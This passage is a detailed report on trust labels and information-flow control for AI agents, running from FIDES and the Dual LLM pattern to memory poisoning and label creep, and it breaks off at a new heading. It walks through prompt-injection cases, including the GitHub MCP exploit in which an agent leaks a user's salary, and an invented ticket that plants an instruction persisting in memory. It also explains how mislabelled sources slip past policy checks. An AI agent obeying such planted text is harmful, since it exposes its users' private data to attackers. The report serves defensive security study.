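# How wrong trust labels spread through AI agent security, and how they are caught

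## What trust labels are and what an agent's security asks of them

A trust label is a mark on a piece of data or a software tool that a security program checks before it lets an AI agent act. The label has two parts. The integrity label is "trusted" if the data comes only from sources that are allowed to steer the agent, and "untrusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label records who may read the data, either as a level such as public or private, or as a list of readers. The idea dates from military computing in the 1970s, and several research groups have recently applied it to agents built on large language models.

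An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which are functions that read email, open files or post messages. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The application passes the conversation so far to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If the model requests a call, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and passes the longer conversation back. Because the application runs the tools, it can apply a security check to each request and decline to carry it out.

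Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The current specification has three roles (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server supplies tools, a host is the application that runs the agent, and a client inside the host connects to the server. Servers may add tool annotations, which are optional statements about a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it can destroy data. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) suggests that a host can use these annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

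An agent receives tool output in the same stream of text as the user's request. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email or a web page that an agent might read, which is called indirect prompt injection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of the emails tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Developers have trained models to resist such instructions and built classifiers to detect them, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out.

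Asking a person to approve each risky call also has a weakness, because the person may stop checking carefully. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent and pay less attention as the prompts pile up. This is why there is interest in a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention.

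### Lattices, joins and two old rules

The theory behind the labels is half a century older than the agents. In the 1993 survey *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu presents the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's definition of an information-flow policy. It consists of a set of labels, a relation that fixes which label's data may flow to which, and a join, the rule for labelling combined data. In the simplest case there are two labels, public and private, and public data may flow into a private document but not the reverse. Integrity labels work the same way. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted document, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one.

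Under Denning's conditions the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound. That bound is the join, written ⊔, and it is the mildest label that is still at least as strict as both inputs:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ private = private

The order of combining makes no difference, so the join of two hundred documents is as well defined as the join of two.

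When labels are reader lists, the join is their intersection, because only someone allowed to read every source should read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an undated post about putting these ideas into products, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered mail in an inbox. An email from Priya previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply written after reading both emails carries the list {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

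When each part has two values, there are four possible labels. The bottom label, (trusted, public), restricts nothing, and the top label, (untrusted, private), restricts the most. The other two, (trusted, private) and (untrusted, public), are incomparable because each is stricter than the other in one respect. Their join is (untrusted, private). So combining two pieces of data that cause little difficulty separately can produce data with the most restrictive label. The GitHub case below depends on this.

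Two rules from the 1970s govern which way data may move. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's rule protects secrets. A program may read only data at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it, so secrets do not flow down. Kenneth Biba's rule protects integrity and works in the opposite direction. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself, so untrusted data does not flow up. Sandhu points out that the two rules are not fundamentally different. If untrusted goes at the top of the integrity scale, both rules permit flow in the same direction and fit into one lattice, which is how the papers on agents draw it.

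These rules are examples of mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces them based on labels and ordinary users cannot turn them off. Sandhu uses an example to explain why ordinary file permissions are not enough. Tom lets Dick read a private file but keeps Harry out. Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry access to the copy. The permission system allows this because the editor runs with Dick's rights, and Dick may share files he creates. If labels are enforced, the copy inherits the original's label, so Harry still cannot open it. An agent that has just read an attacker's text is much like Dick's editor, because it has its user's permissions but may be acting for someone else.

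### Label, propagate, check

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a design by Costa and colleagues, applies this to agents. Microsoft has since added it as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES works in three steps.

Each piece of data gets a label as it enters the system. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Microsoft worked with GitHub, a site where programmers store code in public or private repositories, to extend GitHub's MCP server so that it labels the data it returns. Files and issues (bug reports and requests) from public repositories are now labelled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labelled private and trusted. The server sends the labels in a metadata field that MCP already had, so clients that don't support them still work.

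It is hard to tell which sentence in a long conversation led a language model to a particular output. When propagating labels, FIDES in its basic form therefore cautiously gives each output the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far, which is called the context label. GitHub's command-line coding agent, in an experimental mode, updates this label after every tool result and attaches it to every call. The result of a call is then labelled with the join of the call's label, the labels of its arguments and the labels of any data the tool consulted. Bell and LaPadula's labels normally stay fixed once assigned, whereas a context label can change as the agent works, but only by becoming stricter. This is one cause of label creep, the drift towards the strictest label even when every source label is right.

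**Check before acting.** Before each call a policy engine, which is ordinary software with no model in it, compares the labels with the policy for that tool. It allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. Two policies do most of the work, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

- *Trusted action* allows a call only if the decision to make it arose in a trusted context, and if those arguments that need to be trustworthy are trusted as well.
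- *Permitted flow* allows data to leave only if every recipient is on its reader list.

Permitted flow alone does not stop an injection. The attacker can still trigger a message, but only to recipients already entitled to read it. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for consequential tools, and either trusted action or permitted flow for tools that send data out. A secret may therefore go to people outside its permitted readers if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to send it, because the user presumably wanted it sent. This is a controlled form of declassification, the deliberate loosening of a confidentiality label. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, the deliberate raising of untrusted data to trusted.

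### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the source of the field's standard example. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. In the public repository, where anyone can open an issue, they planted one asking for information about the project's author to be added. The user then told the agent, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

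The agent followed the planted text. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one, where anyone could view it. It contained the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and the names of private projects. Claude Desktop requires confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

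Nobody tampered with a tool in the GitHub MCP attack. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison classed it as a case of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

Microsoft's version of the attack ends with a comment instead of a pull request. An outsider opens an issue in a public repository and asks for content from a private one, contoso/core. The following steps show the run with GitHub's labels in place.

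| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to handle the issue | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Agent reads the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Agent reads a file in contoso/core | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| Agent tries to comment on the public issue | none | call blocked |

The policy forbids an agent whose context is (untrusted, private) from posting to a public channel. That label came from joining the labels of the issue and the file, neither of which had it alone. An agent that works only on public repositories stays at (untrusted, public) and has no private data to leak. One that works only on private repositories stays at (trusted, private), where by assumption no outsider has steered it. Both can finish their tasks without interruption.

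The agent can read the private file as the attacker asks, but it is blocked when it tries to send the contents out. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a variant in which the planted text asks for a file of passwords and keys. The model may read that file too, but the tool for posting comments accepts only data labeled public, so it rejects the call. For the same agent's tool that overwrites files in the repository, the integrity label alone is enough to block a call. The tool rejects every call while untrusted text is in the context, whether or not the context also contains secrets. Both checks work the same way however thoroughly the planted text has fooled the model. Developers can have the software replace either refusal with an approval prompt that names the tool and the label responsible.

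### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The obvious drawback is that a single issue from a stranger can disable an agent for the rest of its run. An older idea from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, helps by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, and never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is conventional software, sits between them.

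Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model, which does the planning, instructs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text in a variable, $VAR1, and returns only the variable's name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and shows it to the user on request. The privileged model directs the whole task without receiving any of the email's text.

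Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model makes the whole effort useless. A user might also paste an attacker's text into the conversation.

FIDES connects the pattern to labels by hiding a result in a variable only if reading the result would make the context label stricter, so trusted parts stay visible. The planning model may still open a variable, but doing so makes the context label stricter. It can also ask the quarantined model for an answer in a restricted format. In one task from Costa and colleagues, the agent must check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, create the calendar event. The quarantined model answers only yes or no. The planning model reads that answer, and a second query extracts the details into another variable, which the planning model passes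 to the calendar without reading. The yes or no is strictly speaking untrusted, but a policy may accept it because it is very unlikely to carry a working injection.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL also builds on the pattern. Willison describes how it turns the user's command into a sequence of steps in a Python-like language and checks each step's inputs and outputs. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL cannot open a variable and accept the consequences, as FIDES can.

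Hiding text this way protects the agent's choice of actions but not their content. An email can still instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent will deliver it. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the actions' arguments to be trusted, which would rule out sending summaries of untrusted mail.

### What the check guarantees

The check is deterministic, so the same labels and policy always give the same decision. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if two states of the stored data differ at most in what is private, applying the sequence of operations from an agent's run to either one gives the same public data.

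The property does not cover the sequence of operations an agent performs. If an agent posts a harmless comment only when a private file mentions a merger, an observer who knows this can infer from the comment that the file mentions one. Timing can leak information in a similar way. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent leaks through the choice of operations. Costa and colleagues say it would in effect forbid any publicly visible write after any private read, which they consider too restrictive.

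All of this depends on correct labels. Kolluri and colleagues write that the policies provably eliminate prompt injection "when data is appropriately labeled and policies are correctly specified". They assume that the user, the planning model and the tool implementations can be trusted, and that the attacker can tamper only with the data that tools fetch. This is a reasonable way to isolate the problem in a laboratory. But with MCP, the tool is often a server that a stranger wrote, and if that server attaches the labels, the proof does not cover mistakes or deliberate mislabeling in its code.

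The experiments also assume that the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks on, none did, after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's scoring errors by hand. But AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers added integrity labels by marking as untrusted every data field that at least one attack targeted. This meant that no attack could arrive in a field marked trusted. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show how often real labels are right.

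Kim and colleagues tested FlowSh, an agent shell (a command line for running programs) that tracks labels on files and network connections. They gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the planted text reached it. All 40 attack runs failed with no human approver available, so security did not depend on the model. The team had configured the file labels to suit each task.

Outside a benchmark, someone has to supply the labels, and some may be missing. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats a tool that the developer forgets to label as trusted and public, the most permissive label available. Microsoft has asked users whether they would prefer a stricter default. FlowSh lets whoever configures it choose the default for unlabelled files, and the paper's example is untrusted and readable only by the user. A forgotten label can therefore make Agent Framework too permissive and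 FlowSh, with that default, too strict.

A wrong label can be too permissive or too strict, and either error can occur on either axis.

| | Too-permissive error | Too-strict error |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity label** | Untrusted data marked trusted: a stranger's issue can steer the agent into consequential calls | Trusted data marked untrusted: the agent stops for approval although only authorised people have influenced it |
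| **Confidentiality label** | Private data marked public, or a reader list with too many names: the agent may send the data to people who should not have it | Public data marked private, or a reader list that omits a rightful reader: the agent cannot send the data to people who may see it |

The last kind arises easily, even with an ordinary email. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from the sender and recipient addresses, but acknowledge that the owner may have shared it more widely since.

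In the GitHub case, one too-permissive label on either axis would have let the comment through. If the issue had been labeled trusted, the context would have been (trusted, private). If the file had been labeled public, the context would have been (untrusted, public). The policy permits both. A user tends to notice when a label is too strict, because a call fails or a prompt appears. When a label is too permissive, the check passes and the log shows an ordinary call that complied with policy.

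## How one wrong label spreads through an agent's work

A company's support team has an agent with four tools, which search customer tickets, read internal documents, post to chat channels and save notes for later runs. The example is invented, but the policy that allows the harm has been published. The ticket search comes from an MCP server, and its developer has annotated it as read-only and closed-world, meaning it deals with a fixed domain rather than an open set of outside parties. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, tools count as open-world by default, so the developer chose the closed-world label deliberately.

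The open-world or closed-world annotation describes what a tool connects to, whereas an integrity label has to reflect who wrote the text. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, a reference page for the standard's PHP toolkit, gives web search as its example of an open world and a memory tool as its example of a closed one. Marking a ticket database as closed is easy to defend, because it looks more like the memory tool: it sits inside the company and holds a known set of records. But customers write the tickets, so the annotation doesn't show that their text can be trusted.

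The host then turns the annotation into a label. Microsoft suggests marking the results of open-world tools as untrusted and the results of tools that require a login as private, but gives no rule for the integrity of closed-world results. The host in this example applies the obvious reverse of the open-world rule and marks them trusted. The login doesn't justify trusting them either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness". It can show that a ticket came from the company's database, but a customer typed the text.

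### The run, call by call

On Friday, Dana, the team lead, asks the agent to summarise the week's refund tickets and save anything useful for next week. One ticket comes from Farid, a customer who is also a guest in a chat channel the company shares with its large clients. Below his complaint, Farid has added a line asking support agents to post next year's price list in that channel. Only Dana and her colleague Eli are allowed to read the price list.

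| Step | Label the system attaches | Context label | Context label with correct ticket labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana makes the request | trusted, public | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Search returns the tickets | trusted, {Dana, Eli} | trusted, {Dana, Eli} | untrusted, {Dana, Eli} |
| Agent reads the price list | trusted, {Dana, Eli} | trusted, {Dana, Eli} | untrusted, {Dana, Eli} |
| Agent posts the list to the shared channel | none | policy allows the call | policy asks a person |
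| Agent saves a note | trusted, {Dana, Eli} | trusted, {Dana, Eli} | untrusted, {Dana, Eli} |

The harm happens at the fourth step. Microsoft has published a policy for the tool that sends a message to a Teams channel, written in Rego, a language for access rules. The policy works through these conditions in order:

1. If the context's integrity label is trusted, allow the call.
2. Otherwise, fetch the channel's members and remove everyone who may read the message. If nobody is left, allow the call.
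3. If anyone is left, ask a person for approval and list those members.

With correct labels the context is untrusted, so the policy goes on to compare the members with the readers:

{Dana, Eli, Farid} − {Dana, Eli} = {Farid}

Dana would then see a prompt warning that the message would disclose the content to Farid. But with the wrong label on the tickets, the policy stops at the first condition and allows the call, returning the reason "The tool call was generated in a trusted context." The reader list on the price list is still correct, but it does not affect the decision.

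One wrong integrity label has therefore also disabled the confidentiality check. Microsoft chose this order so that Dana can tell the agent to send the price list to a new client without having to confirm the request in a prompt. Costa and colleagues call this robust declassification, and the reasoning is sound as long as the integrity label is right.

Microsoft's Agent Framework checks the two parts separately, so its limit on what the comment tool may post applies whether or not the context is trusted. A similar limit on the chat tool would have kept the price list inside the company despite the mislabelled tickets. But the agent would then also stop when Dana really wanted to share something private. A tool with only an integrity check, such as one that overwrites files, would still have run on Farid's instructions.

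Suppose an attacker is trying to get a secret to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Two checks stand in the way, and each relies on a label that has a 5% chance of being too permissive, independently of the other. A policy that requires only one check to pass lets the attack through if at least one label is wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. A policy that requires both to pass lets it through only if both labels are wrong, which has probability 0.05² = 0.25%.

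### The note outlives the run

The agent's note reads, "Post price changes in the client channel once they are final." It doesn't mention Farid or the ticket, and a filter for malicious text wouldn't flag it. In the formal model of Costa and colleagues, anything a tool writes gets the same label as the tool's result. Here every input is labeled trusted, so the note is too. On Monday Eli asks for help with a routine pricing update. The agent retrieves the note and follows it, though the ticket is no longer in its context.

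*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of failure across tasks. When an agent saves outside content to memory, the content can lose the boundary that marked it as untrusted. The trigger for an action then survives without the suspicious wording or the record of its source. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) explain that cryptographic signatures don't solve the problem because the agent really did write the note, so its signature is valid. They also object that planners like FIDES do not keep labels when a model turns what it has read into a saved entry. If a system loses the label at that step, the note later looks like the agent's own work. Keeping the label would not have helped the support team, because the label was already wrong.

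A memory system that reliably preserves labels will also preserve wrong ones. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account on Monday, and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. SPA stores every result with its label and restores the label on retrieval. In a benchmark of linked queries, the tested attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time. But Girrens and Wang assume that whoever deploys the system has set the tool policies correctly. If those policies treated the invoice tool's output as trusted, Tuesday's check would use the restored label and allow the payment. Later queries in the benchmark retrieved a needed result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. The benchmark is designed to encourage reuse, but in a setting like that, an agent would soon reuse a wrong stored label.

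Stronger guarantees about memory also assume that the original labels are correct. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives a derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs, so a memory derived from a wrongly trusted input can be wrongly trusted too. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) offers machine-checked guarantees that an attacker can't raise the authority of a text by having the agent summarise it, passing it through a trusted tool or repeating it in several places. Its monitor assigns the original label according to the channel on which data arrives, and a tool on an approved list counts as a trusted channel. If the ticket search were on that list, Farid's text would be labelled as trusted and every proved property would still hold.

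Some designs would have stopped the wrong label from spreading. The memory system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) marks all tool output as untrusted when storing it, whatever the tool's developer believes about it. *Trident* (2026) treats everything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted at the start of a later task. Under that rule, Farid's instruction would have come back as untrusted on Monday, even though the note had counted as trusted on Friday. However, the rule also downgrades every sound note from earlier tasks.

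A wrong label can also enter halfway through a run. In Agent Framework, a developer can declare one integrity label for everything a tool returns, and according to Microsoft's documentation, this declaration overrides the labels of the tool's inputs. Microsoft recommends the setting for tools that fetch data, not for tools that transform it. If a developer declares a text-shortening tool trusted, its output will be labelled trusted even when the original text was untrusted. Declaring nothing is safer here, because the documentation lists untrusted and public as the defaults for unlabelled tool output. This is stricter than the default in Microsoft's launch post of May 2026.

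### How errors combine over many sources

Agents usually read many sources in one run, and how the labeling errors combine depends on whether they give a source too much trust or too little. The model below is this report's own. It covers only integrity labels and assumes the agent reads everything into one context.

Suppose the agent reads *n* sources, and each is untrusted with probability *q*, independently of the others. An untrusted source is labeled trusted with probability *e*, the miss rate, and a trusted source is labeled untrusted with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate.

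The context label is trusted only if all *n* source labels are trusted. A source can have a trusted label because it is trusted and escapes a false alarm, with probability (1−q)(1−f), or because it is untrusted and the labeller misses it, with probability qe. All *n* labels are therefore trusted with probability ((1−q)(1−f) + qe)ⁿ. In some of those contexts every source really is trusted, so the label is right. Subtracting them leaves the wrong ones:

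P(context wrongly trusted) = ((1−q)(1−f) + qe)ⁿ − ((1−q)(1−f))ⁿ

The opposite error is simpler. If all the sources are in fact trusted, one false alarm is enough to spoil the context:

P(context wrongly untrusted, given that all sources are trusted) = 1 − (1−f)ⁿ

The table applies these formulas with f = 5% in the middle column, and q = 20%, e = 5% and f = 0 in the right-hand column. The right-hand column counts only contexts with at least one untrusted source, so its values are the first formula divided by 1 − (1−q)ⁿ. The rates are illustrative rather than measured.

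| Sources read | All-trusted context wrongly marked untrusted | Context with an untrusted source wrongly marked trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |

Too-strict errors become more common as an agent reads more sources, because the join keeps the least trusted label and a single source wrongly labelled untrusted makes a good context untrusted. Too-permissive errors become rarer for the same reason, since a context is wrongly trusted only if the labeller misses every untrusted source in it. That happens 5% of the time with one untrusted source and 0.25% of the time with two. As the agent reads more, the context is more likely to include a second untrusted source that is labelled correctly, which makes the whole context untrusted despite the error on the first. At ten sources, the too-permissive error rate is 1.6%, and almost all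 of it comes from contexts with exactly one untrusted source.

Across all contexts, including those without any untrusted source, the chance that a context is wrongly trusted rises from 1.0% with one source to 2.1% with five, because the agent is more likely to meet untrusted text. It then falls to 1.4% with ten, as masking outweighs this effect. False alarms also mask misses. Raising *f* from 0 to 5% lowers the 1.6% in the table to 1.0%, because a false alarm on one source can give a context the right label despite a miss on another.

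Labels that are too strict also show up in measurements, such as the number of calls that fail a policy check, which Kolluri and colleagues use to measure how much human attention an agent needs. Even correct labels can noticeably reduce how many tasks an agent completes. When Girrens and Wang switched on label checks, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that their agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed low-integrity tool output to more sensitive actions.

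When a label is too permissive and nothing masks the error, it is harder to notice than an overly strict label. The audit log setting in Microsoft's documentation records blocked calls and calls that needed approval, so it would not record the message to Farid's channel. The documentation also suggests trying the system with enforcement off and turning it on once the rate of false positives is acceptable. This is a sensible way to find labels that are too strict, but a team that adjusts labels until the complaints stop gets no comparable signal about labels that are too loose, and may create more of them.

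When an error is masked, the context label is still right, so nobody has a reason to check the source label and it stays wrong. The context label will be wrong too when the agent does a job in which that source is the only untrusted one.

### Where the model is too optimistic

The assumption of independence fails most seriously when there is an attacker, because an attacker like Farid chooses which source to write to. If he has found out that an agent trusts tickets, he will put the text in a ticket, and the miss rate for that source is effectively 100%. Only the other *n* − 1 sources can then mask the error. With the same rates as before, the probability that all of them carry trusted labels is 0.81ⁿ⁻¹, which is 43% for five sources in total and 15% for ten, compared with 3.1% and 1.6% in the table. For a job that involves only tickets, it is 100%, and an attacker can send as many tickets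 as he likes and wait for such a job.

Errors also cluster by author, since the same developer often annotates all the tools on a server. In the extreme case, the labels in a run are either all right or all wrong. Masking then disappears, and the chance of a wrongly trusted context stays at 5% however much the agent reads. The chance of a too-strict context also stays at 5%, instead of rising to 40% at ten sources. Assuming that label errors are independent therefore underestimates how often a context is wrongly trusted and overestimates how often it is wrongly restricted.

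The third problem comes from a security feature. In a trusted context, FIDES hides text that is correctly labelled untrusted in a variable, but text that is wrongly labelled trusted goes straight into the conversation. The correctly labelled sources can no longer mask the error, because the system has moved them out of the way. A single miss is now enough:

P(at least one missed source in a context labelled trusted) = 1 − (1 − qe)ⁿ

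| Sources read | Wrongly trusted, everything in one context | Wrongly trusted, untrusted results in variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 18.2% |

This table counts all contexts, with q = 20%, e = 5% and f = 0. When the system hides text in variables, permissive errors compound as strict errors do without variables. Strict errors do less harm, since they only hide some harmless text, which the agent may need an extra query to use. Hiding text is still worthwhile, but it makes the accuracy of the "trusted" label more important and removes a safety margin that the simpler design had by accident.

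Masking partly returns if the planning model opens a variable, since the context then becomes untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that tries to avoid this. It can ask the user to endorse the hidden text, which leaves the context label unchanged. In their example, an email lists ten jobs, and one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. If the user endorses an email with a planted eleventh job, the agent can carry out that job too without asking again.

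Labelling individual fields has a similar effect. In the ticket search, the company's software writes the ticket number and status, and only the body comes from a customer. Separate labels would let the planning model read the number while the body stays hidden. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a system that can track fields separately but uses the whole result's label if the developer hasn't labelled them. It concludes that the mechanism is "only as good as the trust labels attached to tool outputs". Finer labels also mean more labels in each run, and with hidden variables each one is another chance for a miss.

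### A wrong name on a reader list

Reader lists behave in a similarly lopsided way, and here the harm doesn't require an attacker. In Alex's inbox, Priya's sales preview carried the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's question {Alex, Marco}. Suppose that Priya had addressed her email to a group, and that the labelling software used an old membership list on which Marco still appeared. Her email would then have the label {Alex, Priya, Marco}, and the join would change:

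{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The agent may now send Marco the sales figures without asking anyone. Unlike in the ticket case, the confidentiality check does run, but it finds Marco's name on the list.

Another email can mask the mistake. If the agent also reads a message that Nadia in finance sent only to Alex, the intersection shrinks to {Alex} and the reply needs approval again. An extra name stays in the intersection only if the label on every other source in the context also includes that person. The label on Marco's own email always includes him, so if the reply draws only on his question and Priya's preview, no other label can remove him. The error also has no effect until the agent writes to Marco, so a test with other recipients wouldn't reveal it.

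A missing name has the opposite effect. Suppose Priya did copy Marco on her email, but the label leaves him out. The intersection is then {Alex}, so Marco is excluded from everything the agent derives from that email, no matter how many other emails list him correctly. But Alex sees an approval prompt with Marco's name in it and can tell at once that something is wrong.

### Correcting the source is not enough

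On Tuesday the developer realises that customers write tickets and changes the annotation to open-world. The system then labels new search results untrusted. Friday's note is still labelled trusted, because the system worked out its label from the old annotation and stored it. Anything the agent has since derived from the note is also still trusted. Government offices have a similar problem with documents that copy their classification from an earlier document.

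If the system has recorded what each item came from, a program can recompute the labels. The note came from Dana's request, the tickets and the price list, so its new integrity label is trusted ⊔ untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted. The program then recomputes the label of everything derived from the note, in the order the agent produced it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) finds the affected items by following recorded "influence" links from the faulty one. Two items are linked if one served as a basis for producing the other, but similar content alone is not enough.

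When an agent's memory contains a wrong record, the actions based on it may need repair too. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a support agent that relies on a faulty tool result and records that order 841 qualifies for a refund. The agent then writes this into a summary of the customer's profile, and can keep using the summary to justify the refund after someone has corrected the source. When a user withdraws the original record, MemTX withdraws the beliefs derived from it and quarantines the summaries until the agent can rebuild them from sound sources. It also marks reversible actions for compensation. If the agent has already paid an irreversible refund, MemTX can only log it as a leak. The same would apply to the price list that Farid has read.

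Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of their design and found no violations in the final code. Earlier in the process, the checking had exposed a defect in which abandoning a transaction failed to trigger the repair of its derived records. They say the main limit of the approach is that "a derivation never written down is never repaired".

Recording derivations is harder for a language model than for a database because nobody can directly observe which input led to which sentence. Ouyang and Hou give each link an estimated weight between 0 and 1 and pass on the untrusted label only along links above a threshold. In one of their tests, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each further link was 30% weaker, so the fifth had a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 works for a single step but drops the label by the fifth, and they conclude that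 chains of that length need a threshold of 0.10 or less. A summary of a summary of a ticket can therefore lose the untrusted label even in a system built to track it. Recording everything in the context as a parent avoids the need to estimate weights, but it marks far more notes as untrusted than the ticket influenced.

*APPA* (2026) takes precautions earlier by marking a tool's result as unknown if the tool has no annotation. It also keeps the identity of the unresolved source in the label. This would help with missing labels, but the ticket search had a label, and nothing about it looked doubtful.

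Few systems are prepared to recover from this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a memory store with 30 planted entries. The best one deleted entries by untrusted source and scored 0.64 on a scale where both doing nothing and wiping the whole store score zero. Every automatic procedure, including that one, failed on instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate memories from trusted sources. Deleting by source would also miss Friday's note, because its recorded source is trusted. Restoring a backup may bring back wrong labels that someone has already corrected, which is why *ClawMMU* keeps its revocations in force after an old checkpoint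 is restored.

Someone also has to find out which source was mislabelled, and the harm may show up in a different run from the one that brought in the text. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe an analyst investigating a poisoned document in GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports. The code contained 1,895 function calls that could have let in the text. Ordinary logs narrowed these only to 1,518, which would take hours to check by hand. Their tool, Origin, analyses the source code using a few labels from the developer, and identified the right call in all eight incidents they studied. But it covers applications with a fixed workflow, not agents like Dana's, in which the model chooses the next step.

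If the support team has no record of derivations, it can search the notes by hand for anything that might have come from a ticket, but nothing in Friday's note shows that it did. The team can instead mark as untrusted every note the agent has saved since the company connected the ticket search. That would stop Farid's instruction from steering another run, but it would also label all the sound notes from that period too strictly.

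## Why labels drift towards the strictest value, and what people do about it

Even if the support team corrects the label on every ticket, document and note, the agent will still finish most long runs in an untrusted context, because a single untrusted source makes the context untrusted for the rest of the run. If each source independently has a 20% chance of being untrusted, the chance that at least one of *n* sources is untrusted is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five sources, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty.

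The context label then correctly describes what the agent has read, but it may be too strict for what the agent does next, a problem called label creep. Suppose Dana asks the agent to summarize the tickets and book a meeting room for Thursday. If the agent reads the tickets first, the room booking counts as untrusted, even though the tickets had nothing to do with it.

### The high-water mark

Label creep appeared in one of the first computer systems to enforce labels. ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system, which several people could use at once, built by the System Development Corporation with US defence funding. Each file had one of four levels, from unclassified to top secret, and could belong to compartments, which are restricted subject areas such as nuclear weapons (Weissman, 1969, *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*). A reader needs clearance for every compartment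 on a document as well as for its level (Landwehr, 1981, *Formal Models for Computer Security*).

While someone was logged in, the system kept a running label for their session and updated it whenever they opened a file:

- new level = max(old level, level of the file)
- new compartments = old compartments ∪ compartments of the file

This is the join for military labels. Weissman called the running label the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves in a bathtub. Every new file took the current mark as its label, and the mark could not fall until the user logged out. A leave rota that an officer wrote straight after logging in was unclassified, but if she had first opened a secret file in a cryptography compartment, the same rota was labelled secret and assigned to that compartment.

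Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "rarely underclassifies, and tends to overclassify" files created late in a session. This overclassification came from the rule itself, not from officials who classify too much. He saw the scheme as a workable compromise between operations staff, who feared too many overclassified files, and security officers, who feared too many underclassified ones.

The effect is worse if a system also raises the labels of existing files. For example, if an analyst working on a secret report adds a word to the office's shared spelling dictionary, the dictionary becomes secret, and colleagues without a secret clearance can no longer open it. Eventually every shared file reaches the level of the most sensitive work anyone has used it for.

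ADEPT-50 avoided this problem because existing files kept their labels. But as Landwehr points out, a session that had read secret data could still write to an existing unclassified file. A program with hidden code, like Harry's text editor in Sandhu's example, could therefore copy secrets into that file.

### Fixed labels and what they cost

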